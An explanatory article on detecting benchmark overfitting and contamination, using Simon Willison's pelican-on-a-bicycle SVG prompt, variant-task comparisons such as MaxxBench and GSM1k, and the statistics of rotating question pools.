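# Question pools and rotating questions as a defence against overfitting to a single benchmark item

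## What goes wrong when a test is one well-known question?

A benchmark is a fixed procedure for testing AI models and scoring the results so that people can compare models. Most benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands of questions, but one of the best known has only one. The software developer Simon Willison introduced it as a joke in *Pelicans on a bicycle* (2024). He gave 16 language models the instruction "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" and published the drawings on his blog.

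SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is a format that stores a picture as text drawing commands, such as a circle of a given radius at a given point. A language model writes text, so it can draw in SVG, but it has to place every part of the picture by writing code. In a June 2025 talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison explained why drawing a pelican on a bicycle this way is hard. Most people cannot remember how the triangles of a bicycle frame fit together, pelicans are difficult to draw, and a pelican is the wrong shape to ride a bicycle. More importantly here, he picked the subject in 2024 partly because he was fairly sure that no SVG file of a pelican on a bicycle existed yet, so no model could have learned from one.

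The early drawings were poor. One from Claude 3.5 Sonnet was two circles joined by a triangle, with a grey oval for the bird's body. Later models drew better pelicans, and for about a year the quality of the pelican tracked the quality of the model surprisingly well, as Willison recalled in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (2026). This gave people a reason to look at the drawings when a new model came out. Readers of the technology forum Hacker News now ask Willison for the drawing if he is late with it. By late November 2026 he had given 163 posts a pelican tag (Willison, 2026). Google had noticed the test too, and briefly showed a pelican on a bicycle in its 2025 keynote. In November 2026 it promoted its Gemini 4 Carbon model with a game in which the player explores the company's campus as a pelican on a bike.

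So a good pelican could now mean either that the model draws well or that its developer prepared it for this drawing. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, wrote that readers raise the second possibility almost every time he posts a new example. His main answer was that a cheating laboratory would get caught. If a model ever produced an excellent pelican, he would test it on other creatures riding other vehicles, and a clear drop in quality would reveal the cheating. He added that even the best models still drew laughably bad pelicans, so any secret training was not working.

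The second point is weaker now. A year later Willison wrote that Gemini's pelicans had all been great for a while, and he praised those from OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models. He also quoted a denial from Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI: "we do not hill climb on svg art". To hill climb is to change a model step by step and keep the changes that raise a chosen score. McLaughlin is a reinforcement learning researcher who helped train GPT-5.1 and several later models, so he was in a position to know. But he could speak only for OpenAI, and he denied only deliberate optimisation. The company's training data could still include pelicans collected with the rest of the web.

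The remaining argument is about getting caught, and Willison has acted on it. In April 2026 a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 20.9-gigabyte file running on his laptop, drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican than Claude Opus* (2026), Willison admitted to a "little glint of suspicion". He used up one of the backup prompts he had kept secret for such an occasion, asking both models for a flamingo riding a unicycle. Qwen won again, so he concluded that Alibaba was probably not cheating. A reader with similar suspicions about GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, proposed a North Virginia opossum on an e-scooter. Willison said in his talk *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026) that the result was excellent and that the other models he tried did not come close.

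Other people have had different results from the same kind of check. Topfi, a commenter on Hacker News, asked the same Qwen model for a sloth on a skateboard and got something barely recognisable. Topfi also reported that Grok 4 Fast could draw a decent pelican but not a mushroom in a rowboat. These single pictures are weak evidence, because a model's drawings vary from one attempt to the next and a sloth may be harder to draw than a flamingo. In a larger comparison, *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) found no sign of pelican-specific training.

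### One question as a sample of a skill

Willison's check depends on the difference between a question and the skill it is meant to test. An item is one question or task in a benchmark, along with the method for grading it. The pelican prompt is an item with very loose grading, since Willison mostly looks at the picture. Training data is the text, code, images and other material from which a model learns. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model's output fits that material better.

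A held-out test consists of items that nobody has used in training, so a model cannot pass it by recalling the answers. The pelican was a held-out item of sorts in October 2024. Willison could not inspect any company's training data, but it could not contain a drawing that nobody had made. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a more formal programme to evaluate models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

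People care about a model's drawing of a pelican on a bicycle mainly as evidence of a wider ability, perhaps the ability to draw unfamiliar scenes in code. NIST's report AI 800-3 (2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do across the larger population of similar questions. If that population is every animal on every vehicle, a test that uses only the pelican on a bicycle samples just one question from it.

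A one-question test misleads even when everybody is honest. Suppose one model can produce an acceptable drawing for 60% of all animal-and-vehicle pairs and another for 40%, and a tester compares them on one pair picked at random. If their successes are independent, the better model passes while the worse one fails only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The reverse happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and the two models tie in the remaining 48% of cases.

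Repeating the question does not solve this. A tester who asks for ten pelicans learns more about how well the model draws pelicans, but very little about how well it draws flamingos. With a single item, a tester cannot tell a model that is good at drawing from one that happens to draw pelicans well. The statistical methods that NIST applied to 22 models on three benchmarks need many items to separate the difficulty of the items from the ability of the models.

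Overfitting adds a different kind of error. In statistics, a curve overfits when it follows its data points so closely that it predicts new points badly. A model overfits to an item when it does better on that item than its skill at that kind of question explains. If *a* is the model's expected score on the famous item and *b* is its expected score on unfamiliar items of the same kind and difficulty, the overfitting is *a* − *b*. Willison makes a rough estimate of this difference when he tries a flamingo on a unicycle.

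### How the pelican could stop measuring drawing

A famous item can lose its value through contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. This can happen unintentionally, because AI companies collect web pages in bulk and Willison publishes his prompt, his drawings and often the code behind them. His original reason for trusting the test therefore began to weaken as soon as he announced it. garrit.xyz's *ASCII art of a dolphin looking into a mirror* (2026) likewise argues that the pelican is now so common online that an outsider can hardly tell whether a company has trained on it.

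The effect of contamination on the score depends on what leaks. A model that has seen the answer to a mathematics problem can repeat it. The pelican prompt has no single right answer, so a contaminated model would more likely produce a drawing that resembles published ones, with the same pose and the same mistakes. Willison joked in 2025 that a company training on his collection would be making a big mistake, because its model would learn to draw very weird pelicans. The weird drawings gave some protection at the time, but they give less now that the collection also includes good ones.

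Developers can also overfit to the pelican without putting it in the training data. They might try the prompt after each training run and keep the changes that improved the drawing, which is the hill climbing that McLaughlin denied. Or they might use the pelican only to choose which version of a model to release. Suppose a company has ten versions that draw equally well overall, but chance differences in training have made each one slightly better or worse at pelicans. If those differences follow a bell curve, the best of the ten pelicans will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The company would then release a model that draws a pelican on a bicycle better than it draws other animals on other vehicles, even though it never trained on the pelican. Willison's check is well suited to finding this pattern if the gap is large enough to notice by eye.

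His check fails when developers train on many similar questions. A company could reward a model for good drawings in thousands of exercises that put an animal on a vehicle, without ever including the pelican. The model's pelican would improve, and so would its flamingo, opossum and sloth. Something like this may have happened at Google. When the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, Jeff Dean, who leads its Gemini work, posted a video of an animated pelican on a bicycle, along with a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe driving a tiny car, an ostrich on roller skates, a turtle on a skateboard and a dachshund driving a limousine. Willison, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), mentioned the video alongside his own threat to test all manner of creatures on all sorts of transport. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page advertises that the model can turn static SVGs into animated graphics.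 In July Willison still doubted that laboratories were training for the pelican itself, but he thought Google might have optimised Gemini for any animal on any vehicle.

Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the pelican is for. Training that improves SVG drawing helps people who want drawings, but it makes the pelican a worse guide to a model's general ability, because drawing has improved separately from the rest. The Qwen model on Willison's laptop beat Claude Opus 4.7 on both the pelican and the flamingo, which is evidence against overfitting to one item, yet he very much doubted that it was more powerful or useful. In July he judged that GLM-5.2 drew better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, but he did not believe that it was in Fable's class. Pelican quality can stop tracking general ability even if nobody trains for the test, since drawing in code is only one skill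 among many, and the pelican never tested the long sequences of tool use that now matter most to him. By September, Willison wrote in *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican* (2026), he was getting the most from comparisons within one model family.

People who liked the pelican test have been looking for replacements. Five days after explaining how cheating on the test would be caught, Willison published a harder version in *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription* (2025). The new prompt specifies a California brown pelican in full breeding plumage, visibly pedalling a bicycle with spokes and a correct frame. The developer behind garrit.xyz switched to a dolphin looking into a mirror, drawn in text characters. According to The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth* (2026), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Anthropic, thinks the pelican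 test is close to maxed out. He had a model turn a paragraph of *The Lord of the Rings* into a 3D scene instead.

Each of these is also a single question, and each became public as soon as its author wrote about it. Tom Gally's *Pelican-bicycle alternatives* (2026) has thirty prompts, such as an octopus operating a pipe organ and a moose conducting a carousel. A developer would have to prepare for thirty drawings instead of one, but all thirty are on the web. The page's code contains an instruction to AI companies' crawlers not to use it for training, but crawlers can ignore it.

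No developer knew that Willison's flamingo was coming until he used it, an advantage that these prompts lack. It could surprise them only once, and he spoke of "burning" it. A benchmark can make the surprise repeatable if the tester asks a different question of the same kind each time, drawn from a question pool, a stock of items that developers do not fully know.

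## Do models do better on a familiar question than on close variants of it?

Willison's flamingo on a unicycle was a quick version of a general test for overfitting. A tester writes variants of a familiar question, changing the details but testing the same skill, and gives the original and the variants to the same model. If the variants are as hard as the original but the model does better on the original, that question had probably appeared in the model's training data or been seen by the developer.

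Equal difficulty is the troublesome part. What a tester observes is a sum:

score on the familiar item − average score on the variants = overfitting + difference in difficulty + chance

More variants and more attempts shrink the part of the gap due to chance, but they don't correct for differences in difficulty. To do that, a tester has to write variants that are as hard as the familiar question, or measure how hard they are for other models and adjust for any difference.

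### A thousand drawings of animals on vehicles

In a July 2026 experiment, Castillo used other models to correct for difficulty. Castillo paired eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts, all worded almost exactly like Willison's. Seven models drew each pairing three times, producing 1,008 pictures for about $80. Four of the models were American (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2).

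Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings into one score per picture.

Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles ranked fifth of the six vehicles, and the famous combination, a pelican on a bicycle, ranked 42nd of 48. That is roughly the rank to expect for a hard animal on a hard vehicle if nobody had given it special attention. The ranking does not rule out special attention, though, because a developer could train on pelicans and they could still rank below cats. Bicycles are also hard, and the judge found a missing or disconnected part in two-thirds of them.

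So Castillo fitted a regression, a calculation that splits each score into parts:

score = the model's general level + the difficulty of this animal on this vehicle + the model's extra for pelicans + its extra for bicycles + its extra for a pelican on a bicycle + noise

An extra is the amount by which one company's model beats the score predicted from its general level and the other models' results. Each extra applies only to pictures of the thing it names. All seven models drew all 48 combinations, so the average score for each combination shows how hard it is.

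None of the seven extras for pelicans was larger than 0.14 points, and none was close to statistically significant. The extras for the exact combination weren't significant either; the largest was +0.35, for GLM-5.2 (p = 0.12). The only significant result was a bicycle extra of +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash (p = 0.022). But Castillo made 21 estimates, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone should produce about one false positive among them.

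Castillo also looked for signs that models were copying a remembered picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other combination was unanimous. However, 81% of all the bicycle pictures faced right, as did 78% of all the pelicans and 20 of the 21 antelopes on scooters. Models repeat details in obscure scenes too. Every picture of a flamingo in a boat included a sun, and 38% of the otters on planes wore scarves.

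These results rule out a large boost for any of the seven models, but not a moderate one, because the 95% confidence intervals extended about 0.6 points either way on average. An interval of that width around GLM-5.2's estimate runs from −0.25 to +0.95, so its true boost could be zero or almost a full point on a five-point scale.

Most of this uncertainty comes from having only three pelicans on bicycles per model. The extra for the combination compares those 3 pictures with the model's 15 other pelicans, 21 other bicycles and 105 remaining pictures. If all pictures vary equally, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/3 + 1/15 + 1/21 + 1/105, and the 1/3 from the pelicans on bicycles accounts for 73% of the total. Asking each model for 27 pelicans on bicycles instead of 3 would have added only 168 pictures and narrowed an interval of 0.6 points to about 0.36.

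More pictures would not help detect overfitting that all the companies share. If all seven had trained on Willison's pelican to the same degree, the average score for a pelican on a bicycle would rise, and the regression would make the combination look easier than it is. The main evidence against this is the combination's low raw ranking, 42nd. If it ranked that low even with a big shared boost, it would naturally be even harder than its rank suggests, which is possible but not very likely.

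Castillo also did not check whether the judge would give the same picture the same score twice, and an unreliable judge makes real differences harder to see. If a company had trained its model on drawing in general, all 48 scores would have risen together, and the experiment would not have detected it.

### Coding tasks with one thing changed

Studies of programming have found much larger differences. DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 programming tasks from the company Datacurve. In each task, an AI agent must make a substantial change to an open-source project, and a hand-written program then checks whether the software behaves as it should. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted them to the projects, which limits contamination. Shi (2026), in *DeepSWE*, a talk on behalf of Datacurve, also described the benchmark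 as a test for agents that have no published solution to retrieve.

In October 2026 Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which alters 89 of these tasks. They changed the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that many agents' scores fell sharply, and repeats the comparison with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 75.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% at the altered ones, a drop of 13.3 percentage points. Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. Qin and colleagues took this as a sign that leading models may be overfitting to specific benchmarks.

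Chance is unlikely to explain drops of this size. The replication used four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. If all attempts were independent, each drop would have a standard error of about 4 points, which puts the drops three to four standard errors from zero. Attempts at the same task are not independent, but even if each task counts only once, the standard errors are 6 to 7 points and the drops are still about two standard errors or more from zero. That calculation also ignores the precision gained by comparing each task with its own altered version.

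Difficulty is harder to rule out. An altered task may require more than the original did, or something more awkward. The two models also lost similar amounts, as they would if the changes had made the tasks 14 or 15 points harder for every model. A regression like Castillo's would attribute the average drop of 14.6 points to difficulty, leaving the two models only 1.25 points either side of it. Qin and colleagues interpret the shared drop mainly as overfitting. The four percentages are consistent with both interpretations, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

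Some of that evidence favours overfitting. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that models that had seen the benchmark's problems in training were more likely to succeed, because they had information needed to pass its underspecified tests. If an agent knew DeepSWE's tasks in this way, changing the requirements would remove the advantage. Qin and colleagues also found Kimi K3.1 Pro stating hidden grading rules that its instructions had never mentioned, but those rules came from a different benchmark, so the finding shows only that this kind of exposure is plausible for Kimi. DeepSWE was also only a few months old, and Datacurve had designed it to resist contamination.

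Comparing two separate benchmarks makes the difficulty problem worse. In May 2026 VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* noted that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on an older benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and zero on DeepSWE. The article suggested that some mid-tier models had been overperforming on easier and possibly contaminated tests. But DeepSWE was hard for stronger models too, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring 32% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 28%. A weaker model can score zero simply because every task is too hard for it, so Haiku's drop is very weak evidence of overfitting.

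### How to make new questions equally hard

An older project shows how much work it takes to match the difficulty of new questions to that of old ones. By 2024, many people suspected that GSM8k, a public collection of school mathematics problems, had leaked into training data. Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, responded with GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new problems meant to replicate GSM8k.

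Scale AI's *Math* describes how the company produced the problems. The company screened 44 people to write them, told the writers how many steps each solution should take, and barred them from using language models or paraphrasing existing problems. Different people then solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and Scale AI discarded any problem on which the two answers disagreed.

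Scale AI also compared the new problems with the old in two other ways. To compare difficulty, it used the success rates of a separate group of 20 people, who solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. Other participants saw four problems from GSM8k and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick the odd one out. If the two sets were indistinguishable, participants would succeed one time in five.

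Hugh Zhang and colleagues, who ran the comparison, found the clearest signs of overfitting in the Phi and Mistral families of models, and little or none in the leading models of the time. Some models also scored too high on the new problems for a large gap to be possible. On Scale AI's leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 96.6% of GSM1k, the new set, so even a perfect score on GSM8k would have been only 3.4 points higher. Mistral Large scored 87.5% and Gemini 1.0 Pro 79.8%, which left room for larger differences. The leaderboard's scoring was slightly more lenient than that in Zhang's paper, because people picked out the models' final answers by hand and so did not penalise unusual formatting.

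The strong models' results also help check whether GSM1k and GSM8k are equally difficult. If GSM1k had been much harder, those models should have scored lower on it too. This check could miss a small difference in difficulty, though, because a model that solves nearly every problem might be barely affected by an increase that hurts a weaker one.

Matching by human performance also has a limit, since people and models find different things hard. Another approach is to check whether a model that does not know the familiar items still finds them easier. An Anthropic study of software bugs allows this on a small scale. *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the researchers gave Claude models source code containing 21 bugs that other people had already found and disclosed. They also asked each model about the bugs without showing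 it the code, to see which ones it might remember from training. Twelve of the bugs were recognised by at least one model, and no model recognised the other nine.

| Model | Found among 12 recognised bugs | Found among 9 unrecognised bugs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 10 (83%) | 5 (56%) | 28 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 (33%) | 1 (11%) | 22 points |

Mythos 5.2 did much better on the bugs that some model recognised than on the rest. Opus 4.5 showed nearly the same pattern even though it recalled none of the 21 bugs, so the recognised bugs were probably easier to find. Mythos's gap was about 6 points larger than Opus's, but finding one more unrecognised bug would have erased that difference. These results therefore give almost no evidence that memory helped Mythos, although the sample is too small to show that it did not.

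### When inconsistency looks like memorisation

A model can also pass one question and fail a close variant because it is brittle, meaning that small changes in a question can change its answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures this with the *reliability gap*, which is the share of questions for which a model gets at least one wording right minus the share for which it gets every wording right. A model with a large gap will often succeed on one wording and fail on another, even if it has seen neither before.

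*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues), a benchmark that Google researchers published in November 2026, shows this happening with new questions. It has 544 prompts that most people would find easy. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four close relatives, and each family is built from a newly written question that had not leaked.

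The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try and got at least one answer right in every family. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Weaker models were much less reliable. Among the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues charted, the least consistent solved 98.5% or more of the families at least once but only 18.6% consistently.

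Memorisation is a poor explanation for these results because the questions were new and most remain private. But someone who saw a model pass one prompt and fail a close variant could easily have suspected memorisation.

Part of the fall comes from requiring several right answers in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The share of variant families that a model solves consistently will therefore usually be lower than its single-try score on a familiar question, even if it finds every question equally hard. A tester should instead compare the single-try score with the average score on the variants. Qin and colleagues did compare averages, so this effect cannot explain the drops on MaxxBench.

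Humanity's First Exam probably overstates how inconsistent models are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are weaker evidence about written mathematics or code. They show why the human checks on GSM1k could not guarantee equal difficulty for models, because a leading model can still get a question wrong that people find trivial.

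If a model's errors are random, they should fall on familiar questions as often as on variants and roughly cancel out over a large set. Deliberate alterations may still bias the comparison. For example, a requirement for lowercase filenames could move a task away from usual programming practice, and a model with strong habits from ordinary code might then ignore the requirement even if it had never seen the original task.

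Researchers could test whether the drop comes from overfitting or from the alterations themselves by writing 89 new tasks, keeping them secret, and altering them in the same ways as MaxxBench. If models also lost about 14 points on the altered versions, the alterations would explain the drop. If they lost only 2 points, the other 12 points lost on DeepSWE would be hard to explain without overfitting. The new tasks would have to be about as hard as the originals, because a model that rarely solves a task can't score much lower on an altered version.

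### Lucky pelicans

Chance matters most when people judge from one or two examples. A model's result on a question can change even when the same test is repeated. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports an experiment that ran four models twice, with identical settings, on 902 GSM8K questions in 6,596 wordings. The models used greedy decoding, always choosing the likeliest next piece of text, so in principle the results should have been the same both times. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of them changed, because the software that runs the models is not perfectly repeatable. The changes went about equally in both directions, so average accuracy hardly moved.

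Drawings vary more because people usually run models with some deliberate randomness. An unusually good drawing is partly luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next one. This is a problem for anyone who checks a pelican only when it looks suspiciously good. Suppose a model can draw an acceptable picture for 60% of all animal-and-vehicle pairs and has never trained on any of them. If a tester sees it pass the pelican and then tries one other pair, the model will fail that pair 40% of the time.

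The tester can avoid part of this trap by asking for new pelicans as well as new flamingos, and leaving the suspicious picture out of the comparison. Castillo did this by having every model draw every combination afresh. Qin and colleagues also reran the original DeepSWE tasks for their comparison.

Drawing more pelicans can't rule out that a model just happens to be good at pelicans, and only testing more variants can help with that. Suppose the familiar item and its variants are equally hard and the model has trained on none of them. Ignoring ties, the familiar item will come first with probability 1/(*n* + 1) when there are *n* variants. That is half the time with one variant and 5% of the time with 19. Willison's check of Qwen used one variant, and Castillo's grid had 47.

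## Why does drawing questions from a pool help, and what does it cost in precision?

Castillo's grid of 48 drawings could expose a model that did too well on one famous picture. A benchmark that takes its questions from a large pool needs such checks less, because one memorised question hardly changes the score.

Suppose a model can solve a share *p* of the questions it has never seen, and has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the pool. It gets all the memorised questions right and a share *p* of the others, so on average

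score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p* = *p* + *c*(1 − *p*)

A model with *p* = 0.4 scores 100% if the whole test is one question it has memorised. With a pool of 100 questions, it scores 40.6% if it has memorised one of them and 70% if it has memorised fifty.

The inflation, *c*(1 − *p*), is larger for weaker models because they would otherwise get more questions wrong. Memorising half the pool adds 30 points to the score of a model with *p* = 0.4 but only 10 points to that of a model with *p* = 0.8, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20. If only the weaker model has memorised anything, it can score higher than the stronger one. For example, a model with *p* = 0.4 overtakes one with *p* = 0.65 once it has memorised about 42% of the pool.

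The formula assumes that the memorised questions are as hard as the rest and that the model always recalls their answers correctly. If the model recalls the right answer for only a fraction *r* of them, the score becomes *p* + *c*(*r* − *p*). Memorising questions that the model could already solve does not raise the score.

### Breadth, unpredictability and reserve

A pool can protect a test in three ways that people often confuse. Breadth means the test contains many questions. Unpredictability means nobody outside the benchmark knows which questions will be asked. Reserve means the models and the people who train them haven't seen most of the pool. Tom Gally's thirty drawing prompts have some breadth but no reserve, because they are all published. Willison's flamingo prompt was held in reserve by being kept secret, but it was only one question.

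The formula shows what each is worth. The model in this table again solves 40% of unseen questions.

| Test | Questions memorised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The same published question every time | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| The same 100 published questions every time | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| 100 drawn at random from 1,000 published questions | 100 of 1,000 | 46% |
| 100 drawn at random from 1,000 published questions | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
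| 100 drawn at random from 1,000 secret questions | None | 40% |

Using 100 fixed questions instead of one only gives a cheating developer more answers to memorise. Drawing the 100 at random from a pool of 1,000 also keeps the developer from knowing which questions will count. Someone who has memorised the answers to 100 questions in the pool will find about ten of those questions in the draw.

Drawing at random from a fully memorised pool gains nothing, because every question drawn has been memorised. Even when the model has memorised only part of the pool, random drawing does not lower its average score. Running all 1,000 questions would also give 46%. Neither the size of the draw nor its randomness appears in the formula, so they matter only if they change what the developer manages to get the model to memorise beforehand.

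Keeping questions in reserve holds *c* close to zero however patient the developer is, but each test uses up some of the reserve. Once a model has answered 100 questions, its provider may have a record of them. If the developer trains on those 100 and the tester draws again from the same 1,000, the average score rises from 40% to 46%. Retiring the 100 questions before the next draw keeps the score at 40%, but a benchmark that runs often can quickly exhaust a small pool this way.

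### Learning the answers or learning the skill

A large pool also gives developers more reason to improve the skill being tested than to have the model memorise answers. In a pool of *N* questions, each memorised answer adds (1 − *p*)/*N* to the score. For a model with *p* = 0.4, that is 60 points if the pool has one question, 0.6 points if it has 100, and 0.006 points if it has 10,000. For a model that has memorised nothing, improving the skill enough to raise *p* by one point raises the score by one point, whatever the size of the pool.

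To gain ten points by memorising, this developer would need the answers to a sixth of the pool, which is 17 questions out of 100 or 1,667 out of 10,000. If every answer takes effort to obtain, teaching the model the skill becomes less work than collecting answers once the pool is large enough.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) mentions driving theory tests as a case in which the questions are public and memorising them is the goal. That is reasonable if the questions cover most of what a driver has to know, since a learner who has memorised every question about road signs knows the road signs. A thousand mathematics problems don't cover mathematics in the same way, so memorising them wouldn't amount to knowing the subject.

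The argument is weaker for language models than for people, because models memorise answers more easily. If somebody has posted all 10,000 answers online, training on them takes little more work than training on 100. A large pool deters developers mainly when each answer is hard to get, for instance when they would have to reconstruct secret questions and pay people to solve them. Even if the pool makes learning a skill easier than memorising the answers, that skill may be narrow, such as drawing any animal on any vehicle.

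### The luckiest of ten versions

A company that releases whichever version of its model scores best, as in the earlier example of the ten pelicans, can get an inflated score even if no version has memorised anything. Suppose it has ten versions, each able to solve 40% of unseen questions. If the test is a single question and the versions succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%, so the company can almost always release a version with a perfect score.

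On a test of 100 questions, chance typically moves each version's score about 4.9 points from the true 40%. The best of ten such scores is on average 1.54 times that distance above the truth, so the released version appears to solve about 47.5%, which is 7.5 points too high. With 1,000 questions, the excess would be 2.4 points. A new draw removes the excess, and the released version will score 40% on average, because the luck that got it chosen doesn't carry over to new questions.

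Real versions of a model are less independent than this, since they tend to fail on the same questions. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the excess shrinks to √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent versions. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions can need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

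The correlation to use also depends on how the benchmark scores are combined. In a family of models that Yang and Chen trained from the same base, it was 0.90 when they pooled the questions from two benchmarks. With an equal-weight average of the two scores, which leaderboards often use, it was only 0.46, because most of the chance variation came from the smaller benchmark, on which the versions were less alike. In the example of ten versions, a correlation of 0.90 would cut the 7.5-point excess to 2.4 points, while 0.46 would cut it only to 5.5.

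Picking the best of several scores inflates the result, and new questions remove that inflation only if they are asked after the pick. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the questions change constantly because users write their own prompts. Yet *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies could test many private versions there and publish only the score they liked best. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. To see how far scores could differ by luck alone, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. A company that published only the 1069 would benefit from luck, even though voters had used new prompts throughout. To remove that advantage, it would have to discard the score and test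 the chosen version again.

Ranking one company's model above another's on a leaderboard involves the same kind of selection. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) randomly split the tasks of each of 14 benchmarks in half, picked the leader on one half and scored it on the other. Across 200 splits of each benchmark, the average gap between the leader's two scores was 2.38 points. Both halves were equally public, so memorisation would have affected them about equally.

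A full benchmark has twice as many tasks as one of these halves, so its bias is smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, Xu and colleagues estimated that the scores of two leaders tied at 79.2% were 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in that leaderboard's top score in 2025 were smaller than this estimated bias. Halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't reduce it, because models can also score well by chance on private questions. Secrecy also doesn't stop developers from using repeated score reports to fit a model to hidden questions.

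### How precise is a score on 100 questions?

New questions bring an uncertainty of their own, since one draw may happen to be easier than another. Like NIST, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger population. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the score on the sample and the score on the whole population, is then

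standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

for a test of *n* independent questions marked right or wrong. A model that scores 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points, so its true level could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%. With 1,000 questions the standard error falls to 1.6 points.

Comparing two models requires one more formula. If their standard errors are SE_A and SE_B and their results on individual questions have a correlation of ρ, then

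standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

When two models answer separate draws of 100 questions, ρ is zero and the difference between their scores has a standard error of 7.1 points. When they answer the same draw and ρ is 0.5, the standard error is 5 points. Sharing questions helps because an unusually hard draw lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of that effect. Wang compares separate draws to exams taken in different years. If one candidate scores 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, last year's paper may just have been easier. With 100 questions, a ten-point gap between two models is 2 standard errors on the same draw but only 1.4 on separate draws.

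A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Wang examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models was about the same as that of a single model's score. The formula gives this result at ρ = 0.5. At that correlation, separate draws need twice as many questions to be as precise as a shared draw.

The penalty is larger for testers who ask each question several times. Averaging many attempts removes the luck in a model's answers, but not the luck of which questions are in the draw. Wang worked out how large a difference between two typical models has to be to reach statistical significance on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems:

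| | One answer per question | Many answers averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each model | 11 points | 8 points |
| Same questions for both models | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

With averaging, separate draws would need 4 to 16 times as many questions to match the precision of a shared draw.

Two random draws of 100 questions from the same pool of 1,000 have ten in common on average, which reduces the standard error of the difference only slightly, from 7.1 points to 6.9.

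Detecting small improvements therefore takes a long test. In one of Miller's examples, a tester needs 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models that answer the same questions. The example assumes that repeated attempts have removed the variation in the models' answers. On the same assumptions, if each model answered a separate draw of questions, each draw would need about 1,450.

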